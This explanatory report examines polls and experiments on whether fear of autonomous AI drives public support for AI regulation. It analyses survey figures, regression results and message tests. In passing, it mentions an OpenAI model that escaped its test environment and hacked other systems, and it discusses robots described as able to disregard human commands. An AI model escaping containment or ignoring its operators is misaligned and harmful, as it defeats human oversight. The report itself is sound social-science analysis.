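When the same Germans picked one main focus for the governance of AI, 45.3% chose human control and supervision, far more than chose transparency (13.0%), data protection (11.7%) or robustness and security (4.7%). People might choose control because they expect AI to escape human control, or because they want, for example, a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis.

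## Do people who fear autonomous AI want stricter regulation?

People who see more danger in AI are more likely to want governments to slow it down or ban parts of it. It is much less clear whether the same is true of people who fear autonomous AI in particular, because the studies that compare individuals' fears with their policy views measured how risky people think AI is in general. A link is also hard to detect because most Americans want regulation whatever they fear.

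### How many people want regulation

In Quinnipiac University's poll of September 2026, 86% of American adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% opposed it. A larger share, 91%, said it is very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. The poll also offered four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. An Egyptian news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the remaining results.

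| What AI companies should do | Share |
|---|---|
| Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Slow down for the same purpose | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 14% |
| Speed up | 5% |

77% wanted companies to stop or slow down. According to El Balad, 81% also said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation, although 69% thought it was important to keep competing with China.

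*Politico*'s poll of the same month found less support for a stricter measure, a pause in AI development. 48% favoured a pause, 31% favoured continuing and 22% didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These add up to the 63% in *Politico*'s own summary, which Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes.

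The pause option combined the idea that AI is already "good enough" with the idea that a pause would reduce the risks. Someone who sees no need for better chatbots than today's could choose it without being very afraid of AI, while someone terrified of AI might hesitate to call it good enough.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 respondents in each country. Across all six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the results. In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

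Among people who gave an opinion, about 80% wanted to slow or stop AI in both the Quinnipiac poll and the Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times. The overall figures differ more because 32% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or didn't answer, compared with about 4% in Quinnipiac's poll. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing, while Quinnipiac found 77% support. In *Politico*'s poll, 61% of those who gave an opinion supported a pause, which makes sense because a pause is a bigger step than slowing down.

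In an Associated Press-NORC poll that asked more directly about human control, about 8 in 10 adults said it is extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About as many gave the same priority to protecting workers, so this support may not reflect a specific fear of autonomous harm. As in the German survey, people can also want human control without expecting AI to escape it.

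### What 86% support leaves to explain

When nearly everyone supports a policy, fearful people can't support it much more than the rest. In Quinnipiac's poll, 33% of adults were more concerned about autonomous agents than about people using AI to do harm, while 67% gave another answer or none. Safety standards were supported by 86%, and the remaining 14% included people without an opinion. The group that feared agents more could include none of that 14% or, at the other extreme, all of it.

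| Where the 14% without support were | Support among the 33% who feared agents more | Support among the other 67% |
|---|---|---|
| All among the other 67% | 33 / 33 = 100% | (67 − 14) / 67 = 79% |
| All among the 33% | (33 − 14) / 33 = 58% | 67 / 67 = 100% |

The totals alone don't show which group was more supportive of standards, those who feared agents more or everyone else. At one extreme, if everyone who feared agents more supported standards, at least 79% of the others did too, a gap of at most 21 points. At the other, if all of the others supported standards, at least 58% of those who feared agents more did too.

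A correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, gives another sense of the limit. In the first extreme it would be

(0.33 − 0.33 × 0.86) / √(0.33 × 0.67 × 0.86 × 0.14) = 0.28

Squaring this number gives 0.08, so even if everyone who feared agents more wanted safety standards, that fear would account for only 8% of the variation in support. A motive such as malice or indifference could account for even less if only some of the 33% imagined it.

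The range of possible answers is much wider for the question about pace, because only 30% of adults wanted development to stop. If all of them were among the 33% who feared agents more, 91% of that group wanted a stop and nobody else did. If none of them were, 45% of everyone else wanted a stop. Fear of autonomous agents could therefore be strongly related to wanting to stop AI development, even if it is barely related to wanting safety standards.

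*Politico*'s totals also show only that between 17% and 76% of the people who saw at least a moderate risk of destruction favoured a pause. At least 24% of them did not choose one, so for many people even a fear of human extinction was not enough reason to stop developing AI.

### Breakdowns by party and by fear

The published results of these polls include breakdowns by party, which reveal little about individual fears. In *Politico*'s poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters. Among Harris voters, 58% supported a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. The more fearful group was also more supportive of a pause, but the two groups differed more in support (14 points) than in fear (10 points).

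The 10-point difference in how many Harris and Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk could explain at most 10 points of the difference in their support for a pause. The other 4 points may exist because Harris voters were also more likely to call the risk significant, or because Trump voters followed a president who opposes a slowdown. They may also be due to chance, since the margins of error are wider for subgroups than for the full sample.

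CBS News's September poll comes closer to comparing fears with policy views. Concern that AI will take jobs was especially strong among people who wanted the government to restrict AI rather than promote it. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. So some people who fear a rogue AI and support restrictions may support them because they worry about jobs.

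The same person can worry about both job losses and killer robots. A 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, interviewed about the Associated Press-NORC poll, said that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He then brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots "came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to it. If a survey asked someone like him about killer robots and regulation, he might say that he fears the robots and supports regulation. An analyst could easily conclude that he wants regulation because of the robots, even if his main reason is jobs.

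Breakdowns by party can also hide disagreement about what to regulate. According to WSHU's public radio report *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), nearly three quarters of voters in Quinnipiac's poll were more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails. Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy said they included both Democrats and Republicans. But in the same poll, 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed an AI data centre in their community. Malloy linked this opposition to concerns about the environment, noise and energy use, so a person can want tough limits on the AI industry without fearing AI itself.

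### People who see more risk want more regulation

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the 2023 supplement to the AIMS survey, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July of that year. Because the data include each person's answers on both subjects, they can show whether the people who fear autonomous AI also want stricter regulation.

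Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by averaging four statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | 3.86 |
| Robots/AIs may harm me personally | 4.39 |
| Robots/AIs may harm people in the USA | 4.94 |
| Robots/AIs may harm future generations | 5.07 |

The last three are the AIMS survey's questions about threat. Neither they nor the statement about extinction mention a motive. AI is the subject of every sentence, which may have made people who worry about misuse slightly less likely to agree, but someone who expects terrorists to use AI could still agree that it may harm future generations.

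Bullock and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans worry AI could make "critical errors" and harm individuals. That is a fear of accidents, but the four statements don't support this interpretation over the others.

The researchers then measured support for two levels of regulation, again on scales from 1 to 7. For slowing AI down, they averaged ratings of three statements: support for public campaigns to slow development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation, with the last reverse-scored. For bans, they averaged support for three measures: a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train such AI, and a global ban on developing sentience in AI.

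Support for slowing down AI averaged 4.79 and support for bans averaged 4.71. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4 but well below the maximum, so people who fear AI could score higher than the rest. This makes these scales more useful than Quinnipiac's question about standards for studying how fear relates to support for regulation.

Bullock and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how one answer relates to another among people who are alike in the other measured respects. They ran one regression for slowing down and one for bans, and estimated them together because people who supported one tended to support the other. The coefficients are in standard deviations, which measure how spread out the scores are. For perceived risk, one standard deviation was 1.62 points. A coefficient of 0.5 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the predictor scored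 half a standard deviation higher on support. The table shows the results when the model included all the predictors at once.

| Predictor | Slowing down | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk had by far the strongest link with support for both slowing down and bans. On the original scales, someone who rated the risk one point higher typically scored about half a point higher on support for slowing down and 0.6 points higher on support for bans. Age, sex, income and other background characteristics accounted for only 8% of the variation in support for slowing down and 6% for bans. Adding trust raised these shares to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk as well raised both to 46%.

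The link was stronger for bans than for slowing down. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. It could mean that people who expect an AI to act on its own prefer to ban it, since two of the three statements about bans mention AI smarter than humans and the third mentions sentience, or that people who see great danger of any kind want stronger measures. The risk score can't distinguish between these explanations.

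Bullock and colleagues write that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but this holds only when comparing people with the same level of trust in AI companies and in AI itself. Before they adjusted for other factors, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for either policy. People who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies and AI, and those kinds of trust go with less support for regulation.

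The measure of trust in government was also unusual, because two of its three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks regulation is impossible has little reason to support it, even if they distrust AI. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the coefficients for trust in government fell to 0.08 for both policies, while those for perceived risk hardly changed.

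All the answers came from one survey at one time, so they don't show what caused what, as Bullock and colleagues acknowledge. For example, people who want AI banned because they dislike technology companies may describe it as more dangerous to support their case. The data are public, and the same respondents also rated whether language models seek power and have motivations of their own. Researchers could check whether those beliefs are linked to support for bans among people who see the same amount of risk.

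### Many supporters were not very worried

In an earlier poll that covered both fears and policies, fear of extinction related differently to two kinds of regulation. Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 US adults on Prolific in April 2023 and adjusted the results to match the population. An estimated 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research, while 25% opposed it. 70% said a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, and 21% said it should not.

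The researchers examined how respondents' views on each policy related to three beliefs: whether AI would do more harm than good, how much they worried about AI in daily life, and how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 50 years. In their model, they varied one belief at a time, held the others at the sample median, and controlled for background characteristics such as age and party.

| Belief | Support for a pause | Support for an FDA-style regulator |
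|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good | Higher | Higher |
| Worry about AI in daily life | Higher | Somewhat higher, but not robustly |
| AI is likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Higher | Somewhat higher, but not robustly |

People who expected AI to do more good than harm were more likely to oppose both policies. But people who thought extinction was likely showed clearer support for a pause than for a regulator. Perhaps they didn't trust an agency to control a technology that could kill everyone. The difference may instead come from the questions, because 70% already wanted a regulator and a yes-or-no answer can't show how strongly they wanted one.

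Politics could also matter. Democrats favoured an FDA-style regulator more than Republicans did, but no party difference was found in support for the pause. The pause that technology leaders had called for didn't necessarily involve the government, so a Republican who feared AI could support it without wanting another federal agency.

Much of the support for regulation came from people who were not very afraid. Only 28% of adults worried at least a fair amount about AI in daily life, while 70% wanted a regulator. So at least 60% of the regulator's supporters (42% of all adults) worried only a little or not at all. Likewise, 22% of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, so at least 57% of the people who supported a pause did not think extinction was that likely.

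People can support AI regulation without fearing AI, just as they can support food safety rules without worrying about poisoning at every meal. Campaigners therefore can't take support for an AI regulator as a sign of fear, let alone fear of autonomous AI.

Women in the poll were less likely than men to think AI would become more intelligent than people, but more likely to support a pause. If people wanted a pause mainly because they expected superhuman AI, women would probably have supported it less than men did. Women may have been more worried about ordinary harms, or more cautious about new technology in general.

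A comparison with another poll also shows that more pessimism doesn't always come with more support for regulation. In January 2023, Monmouth University pollsters described AI as the creation of "computers that can think for themselves". Rethink Priorities suggests that this description could make people imagine a hostile AI. In Monmouth's poll, 41% of people expected more harm than good and 55% favoured an FDA-style regulator. In the Rethink Priorities poll, the figures were 31% and 70%. The samples and dates differed too, so the comparison doesn't show that a frightening description makes people less willing to regulate.

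### A specific fear may stand in for general worry

A person who fears a machine takeover probably also fears job losses, fake videos and scams. In October 2025, the organisation Clearer Thinking asked 403 people in the United States to rate their concern about 16 possible problems with AI, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). People who were more concerned about any one problem tended to be more concerned about every other one, and the average correlation between two concerns was 0.48 (Travis M., *Study Report*).

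A factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variance. This is almost what the correlations alone would predict. If all 16 concerns correlated with one another at 0.48, the main factor would account for

(1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 = 0.51

Travis M. interprets this factor as an overall level of concern about AI. Some of it may also come from a habit of giving high ratings.

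General concern can make a specific fear look politically important when it isn't. Suppose that general concern correlates at 0.69 with each of the 16 worries. Any two worries would then correlate at 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.48, even if they had nothing else in common. Now suppose that general concern also correlates at 0.6 with support for regulation. Fear of superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would then correlate with that support at

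0.69 × 0.6 = 0.41

A correlation between fear of superintelligence and support for regulation doesn't show that the fear causes the support. General worry about AI could lead people both to fear superintelligence and to want regulation. Fear of low-quality AI articles would then have the same correlation with support, and neither fear would have any effect of its own. To test this, a researcher would have to compare people who are equally worried about AI in general but differ in how much they fear superintelligence. If the more fearful among them didn't want more regulation, that fear would not explain any additional support.

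The same problem affects Gruetzemacher and colleagues' comparison of voters and experts, and the four risk statements that Bullock and colleagues used. Answers to the four statements were so consistent that their average was a reliable measure of general danger, but the average can't show whether fear of extinction mattered more than fear of personal harm.

However, general concern left about half of the variance unexplained, and some of that probably reflects real differences in what people fear. For example, conservatives in the Clearer Thinking study were less concerned than progressives about AI causing inequality (a correlation of −0.22) and discrimination (−0.16), but the study found no such difference for the other 14 worries. These differences are small, but they suggest that people weren't only reporting how much they dislike AI.

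The ranking of the worries also supports this. The top three were misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control, which mostly involve people using AI against others. Weapons that kill without human oversight ranked sixth, people ceding control to AI seventh, and superintelligence thirteenth. This fits Quinnipiac's finding that more people worry about misuse than about autonomous agents.

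Even the superintelligence item doesn't isolate a motive. Its short definition described an AI that surpasses people and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". About half of the participants also read a longer description of each problem. The one for superintelligence included examples of both misuse, where a person uses such an AI to control the world, and indifference, where an AI takes over the planet's resources because its goal is to make money. Someone who rated the item as extremely concerning could have been reacting to either.

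### The motive could still decide which rule people prefer

People who imagine dangerous AI differently may all support regulation but disagree about what it should require. Safety standards appeal to almost everyone because they can cover nearly any danger. They might require a company to fix a faulty sensor, to make its AI refuse to help design a virus, or to keep a way of switching the AI off. With more specific rules, people would have to choose which dangers to address.

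The table lists the rules that each picture of dangerous AI would give people a reason to prefer. These are inferences, because the surveys here haven't asked people to describe the danger they imagine and then choose between such rules.

| Picture | Rule it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | A ban | A clever AI that wants to hurt people might hide this during tests |
| Rebellion | A ban on AI that could resent control, or shutdown powers | Shutdown powers help only if the AI can't resist them |
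| Accident | Testing before release | Tests can find faults, and engineers can repair them |
| Indifference | Testing and shutdown powers | Tests may reveal harmful ways of reaching a goal, and operators may need to stop the AI |
| Misuse | Liability for users and limits on access | Punishment can deter people, and criminals can't use an AI they can't get |

A person who imagines a malicious AI has little reason to care about liability for users, because no user is to blame. Someone who fears criminals using AI might see a ban as excessive, just as many people want to punish dangerous drivers without banning cars. If people reason like this, the motive they imagine could strongly affect which laws they prefer while hardly affecting their support for regulation in general.

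Quinnipiac's figures allow for exactly this. Suppose that 45% of the people who feared autonomous agents more wanted development to stop, compared with 23% of everyone else. The total would be

0.33 × 0.45 + 0.67 × 0.23 = 0.30

which matches the 30% in the poll. Both groups could still have supported safety standards at the same rate of 86%. An analyst who looked only at standards would conclude that the source of the danger made no difference, even though one group was twice as likely to want a stop.

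Some evidence fits the idea that different fears lead people to support different rules. In the Rethink Priorities poll, people who expected extinction were clearly more in favour of a pause but not clearly more in favour of a regulator. Bullock and colleagues found that perceived risk was more strongly linked to support for bans than to support for slowing down. But both results concern how much danger people saw, not what they thought would motivate the AI. Someone who expects extinction might want the strictest rule on offer whether they picture a hateful machine or terrorists.

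People may also not match dangers to remedies as neatly as the table does. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous, but more people opposed a government ban than supported one. Many Americans also want to compete with China or expect medical breakthroughs, so they might reject a ban even if they think it would be the safest choice.

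Fear can also reduce support for a particular rule. Authoritarian control was among the three greatest worries in the Clearer Thinking study. A person who fears that the government will use AI to spy on citizens may not want officials to decide which AI systems stay on, while someone who fears that AI will rebel might want those officials to be able to shut down any data centre in the country.

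## Does changing the picture of the danger change what people want done?

People who fear AI may support regulation only because a general worry about AI leads them to both views. A survey that records what people already think has trouble ruling this out, but an experiment can. Suppose 400 of 1,000 respondents are worriers, and a researcher randomly assigns half the sample to read about a rogue AI and the other half to read about criminals who use AI. Each half should get about 200 worriers, and in 95 of 100 such draws it will get between 185 and 215. Random assignment also roughly balances traits that nobody measured, such as a love of science fiction. If the first half then wants stricter rules than the second, by more than chance could explain, the cause must be what they read.

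But the whole text affects people's answers, not only the part that interests the researchers, so what they kept the same matters as well as what they changed.

### Robots that can ignore an order

The study that comes closest to testing the rebellion picture is almost ten years old. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. Participants then gave their views on robots in general.

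People who had seen the autonomous robots considered robots a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety (which the researchers call realistic threats) and to what makes humans distinctive (identity threats). They also had a more negative attitude towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. The differences in threat were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them, but they were not necessarily large.

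So describing a machine differently can change what people want done about it, if opposing research counts. But a robot can disregard a command without resenting it, for example because it has another goal or a mechanical fault. People may also have thought a robot that decides for itself was cleverer and more capable of damage, so the description probably changed how much harm they thought the robot could do, as well as how obedient they thought it was.

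Złotowski and colleagues also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Both kinds of threat partly accounted for the opposition to research, and realistic threats were often the stronger of the two. That category combines safety with jobs, and a robot that needs no operator obviously threatens operators' jobs, so some participants may have opposed research without imagining a revolt. This part of the result is also weaker than the rest, because the researchers assigned the descriptions but not the feelings of threat, which makes the link between feeling threatened and opposing research again a correlation.

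### Films and the words "killer robots"

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding to kill, call them "killer robots". Their opponents say the campaigners use this language to frighten the public with science fiction. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the idea in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018) and described the results on the politics site Good Authority.

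Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, several of which featured killer robots. Half answered this before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had the films fresh in their minds. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

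Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With about 500 people in each half and opinion evenly divided, the difference between the halves would have to reach about

1.96 × √(0.25 / 500 + 0.25 / 500) = 0.062

or 6 percentage points, to stand out from chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a small one.

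People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is a correlation, since people choose their own films. The questions were asked in random order, and opposition was even stronger among fans who answered the ones about films first. That is better evidence that the films themselves matter, but the effect appeared only among the most devoted fans, a small part of the sample.

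Young and Carpenter conclude that most Americans who oppose these weapons have real objections that don't simply come from films. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. The reminder result supports this conclusion less than it may seem to, because most adults have known about *The Terminator* for years and a question about it can hardly give them a new picture of AI. Both halves of the sample may have had the same robots in mind. Bode et al. (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, write that researchers still know relatively little about whether stories about AI influence what different publics think.

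The finding about the label has more support. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that people were no more or less willing to support a ban campaign called the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" than one described as a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. Practical arguments seem to have more influence. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. The choice of enemy may matter too, since *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* warns that the "terrorist" targets common in such experiments may artificially raise approval.

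These studies are about weapons that an army uses on purpose. A respondent might fear that the weapon will shoot the wrong person, that nobody will be held responsible for what it does, or that it will turn on its own side. The label "killer robots" covers all three, so even a large effect from the label would not have shown which fear mattered.

### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They tested whether talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing.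 ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

The table shows the effects of the headlines about existential risk. The third study repeated questions from the first two with 4,800 new participants.

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
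| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate risks | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

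The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise of 0.28 is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. On a ten-point version of the same question, the third study found a rise of 0.31, which was not significant after the correction. The only sign of distraction was a drop of 0.42 in the rated impact of immediate risks, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of that study, participants considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones.

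The experiments show less about how beliefs about the danger affect policy views than their size suggests. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI policies in the second study, and also asked about a petition for responsible AI development, but the article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact. The headlines therefore changed what people believed about the danger, but it is unclear whether they changed what people wanted done.

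The two sets of headlines also differed in who or what starts the harm, how many people suffer and how soon, and any of these could explain a difference between the groups. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential risk story as one in which AI escapes human control, whereas the immediate risks include deepfake pornography, which people make on purpose, and bias, which may be unintentional.

### Views before and after a talk or a video

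Some studies survey the same people twice instead of comparing groups. The Existential Risk Observatory asked its 500 American and Dutch participants to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, then showed them an article or a video about the danger and asked again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

Every participant saw something alarming, so there is no comparison group to show how answers would have changed without it. Participants who answer the same question before and after a warning about AI can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. Others may have given a careless number the first time and thought about it properly the second.

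The Observatory also reports that awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on what they saw. One reader pointed out that it counted a rise in someone's estimated chance of extinction as a success, but a fall as no effect. If estimates had changed at random, with a third rising, a third falling and a third staying the same, this method would still have shown an effect in 33% of people. The average increase of 6.8 points doesn't have this problem, since rises and falls cancel out in an average.

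It is also hard to know what in the material persuaded people. Readers of the study noticed that a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings had done especially well, and one attributed this to Hawking's reputation. Another replied that most of the video was an interview with a documentary filmmaker, James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done especially well.

The Observatory found widespread support for government involvement in regulation among participants who had become more aware of the danger, but that support could have been just as widespread before. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise with awareness.

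*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University that was much more worried to begin with. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less (correlation −0.38). Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. But these people had chosen to attend an event on AI and extinction, and this study also had no comparison group. Agreeing that the risk should be a priority is also much less specific than supporting a particular law.

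### Messages that put misuse beside rogue AI

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tested messages that covered both misuse and autonomous harm. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each sentence. Conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women took part in separate groups. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that one story in favour of safety guardrails worked with all four groups.

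The story starts with problems people know, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It moves on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others. It then covers future dangers from humans using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control other people, and from AI "all-by-itself". It ends with what the government could do.

This covers almost exactly the contrast that matters, but it presents both threats in one story. Someone who hears about terrorists and then a rogue machine, and likes the guardrails at the end, could be responding to either threat or to the data centres. A proper comparison would need separate groups, one hearing only about the terrorists and another only about the machine.

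*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared themes by testing messages on 1,063 people. It found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise the public, and existential risk the least. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and they wanted to learn how to get people involved in AI governance. That is no reason to doubt the ranking, and an organisation worried about extinction probably wouldn't have hoped for this result. But the study ranked harms rather than the motives people attribute to AI. People may find it easier to act to protect their children than to prevent the end of the world, regardless of who or what would cause it.

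The most informative experiment on policy came from a master's student at the University of Oxford. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes how 1,200 Americans responded to warnings about existential risk from AI that differed in emotional tone. A fearful message raised people's sense of the risk most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. A hopeful message raised support for regulation most, because it also made people believe that regulation would work.

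People who were more frightened did not always want more regulation. In the Rethink Priorities poll, expecting extinction was more clearly linked to support for a pause than to support for a regulator. This may be partly because people who are afraid but have little faith in regulation prefer a pause.

### Harms without a villain

Support for regulation can also change when neither people nor machines intend harm. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2024), Heinrich and Witko gave people information about how technology would affect certain kinds of work. According to Bullock and colleagues, presenting AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Heinrich, Archer and Witko later ran two experiments, described in *Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, that looked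 at firms and workers separately. They concluded that it is the fate of the workers that shapes views on policy.

An experiment with parents shows that people can want a rule without changing what they do themselves. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, 482 parents read that AI tools erode children's skills in quantitative reasoning, and 511 others did not. The first group believed more strongly that unrestricted tools do long-term damage, by 0.43 standard deviations. These parents were just as keen as the others to get the tools, but more in favour of restrictions for everyone. They may have worried that their own child would fall behind if classmates kept using AI.

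Descriptions of AI can also lower support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI and the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies that help firms adopt AI.

These results make experiments about rogue AI harder to interpret. If news about jobs or homework is enough to change what people want from the government, a text about a hateful machine might do so just because it describes another bad outcome, whether or not the machine is hateful.

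### A choice between two rules

The largest of these experiments varied the rules instead of the danger. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages and the researchers vary the contents of each package at random. One of the pairs looked like this:

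| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rule | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Someone who prefers Proposal 1 may want safety, trust governments more than companies, or dislike international rules, and one choice can't show which. Other pairs might combine safety with technology firms, or innovation with government. Each person judged nine pairs, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Over some 128,000 choices, safety appeared about equally often with each of the other features, so if people chose the safety proposals more often, safety must have been the reason.

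They did, by 12 percentage points. Because one proposal in each pair has to win, this means that proposals for safety won about 56% of the time and proposals for innovation about 44%. The preference was actually stronger than that, since in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose and safety could neither win nor lose. In the other 57%, the proposal for safety must have won about

(0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) / 0.57 = 0.61

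or roughly six times in ten. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large.

People favoured safety by a similar margin in all three areas, but their views on who should make the rules varied. They had no clear preference between governments and firms for AI in the workplace, but wanted governments in charge for policing and warfare. Their support for international rules was clearest for warfare. This is the best experimental evidence so far that people can agree on the need for safety and still want different rules for different dangers. However, workplaces and battlefields differ in many ways, including how many people might die, so it is unclear which differences explain these views.

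People who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't assign anyone to see more risk, so this result is a correlation, like the one between fear and support for regulation in ordinary surveys. Before each set of pairs, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The researchers randomised the rules that followed, but didn't tell any group that the AI had a different motive.

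The AI Policy Institute's poll *The AI Safety Majority* has the same limit on a smaller scale. It asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%, with the lowest figure for national security testing of the most capable models. The wordings differed in what the government would do, so the 19-point range shows how much support depends on the proposal rather than on the danger.

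### The motive never changes alone

None of these experiments varies the motive of a dangerous AI while holding the harm constant. Złotowski and colleagues came closest, but they varied whether robots could disobey and gave the robots no motive for disobeying. None of the researchers asked about the same law while varying whether the danger came from malice, indifference or misuse.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the effects of describing AI in human terms, finds a similar gap. It suggests that such language may make imagined machine minds feel vivid and so affect which dangers people worry about, but says the language's causal role still needs research.
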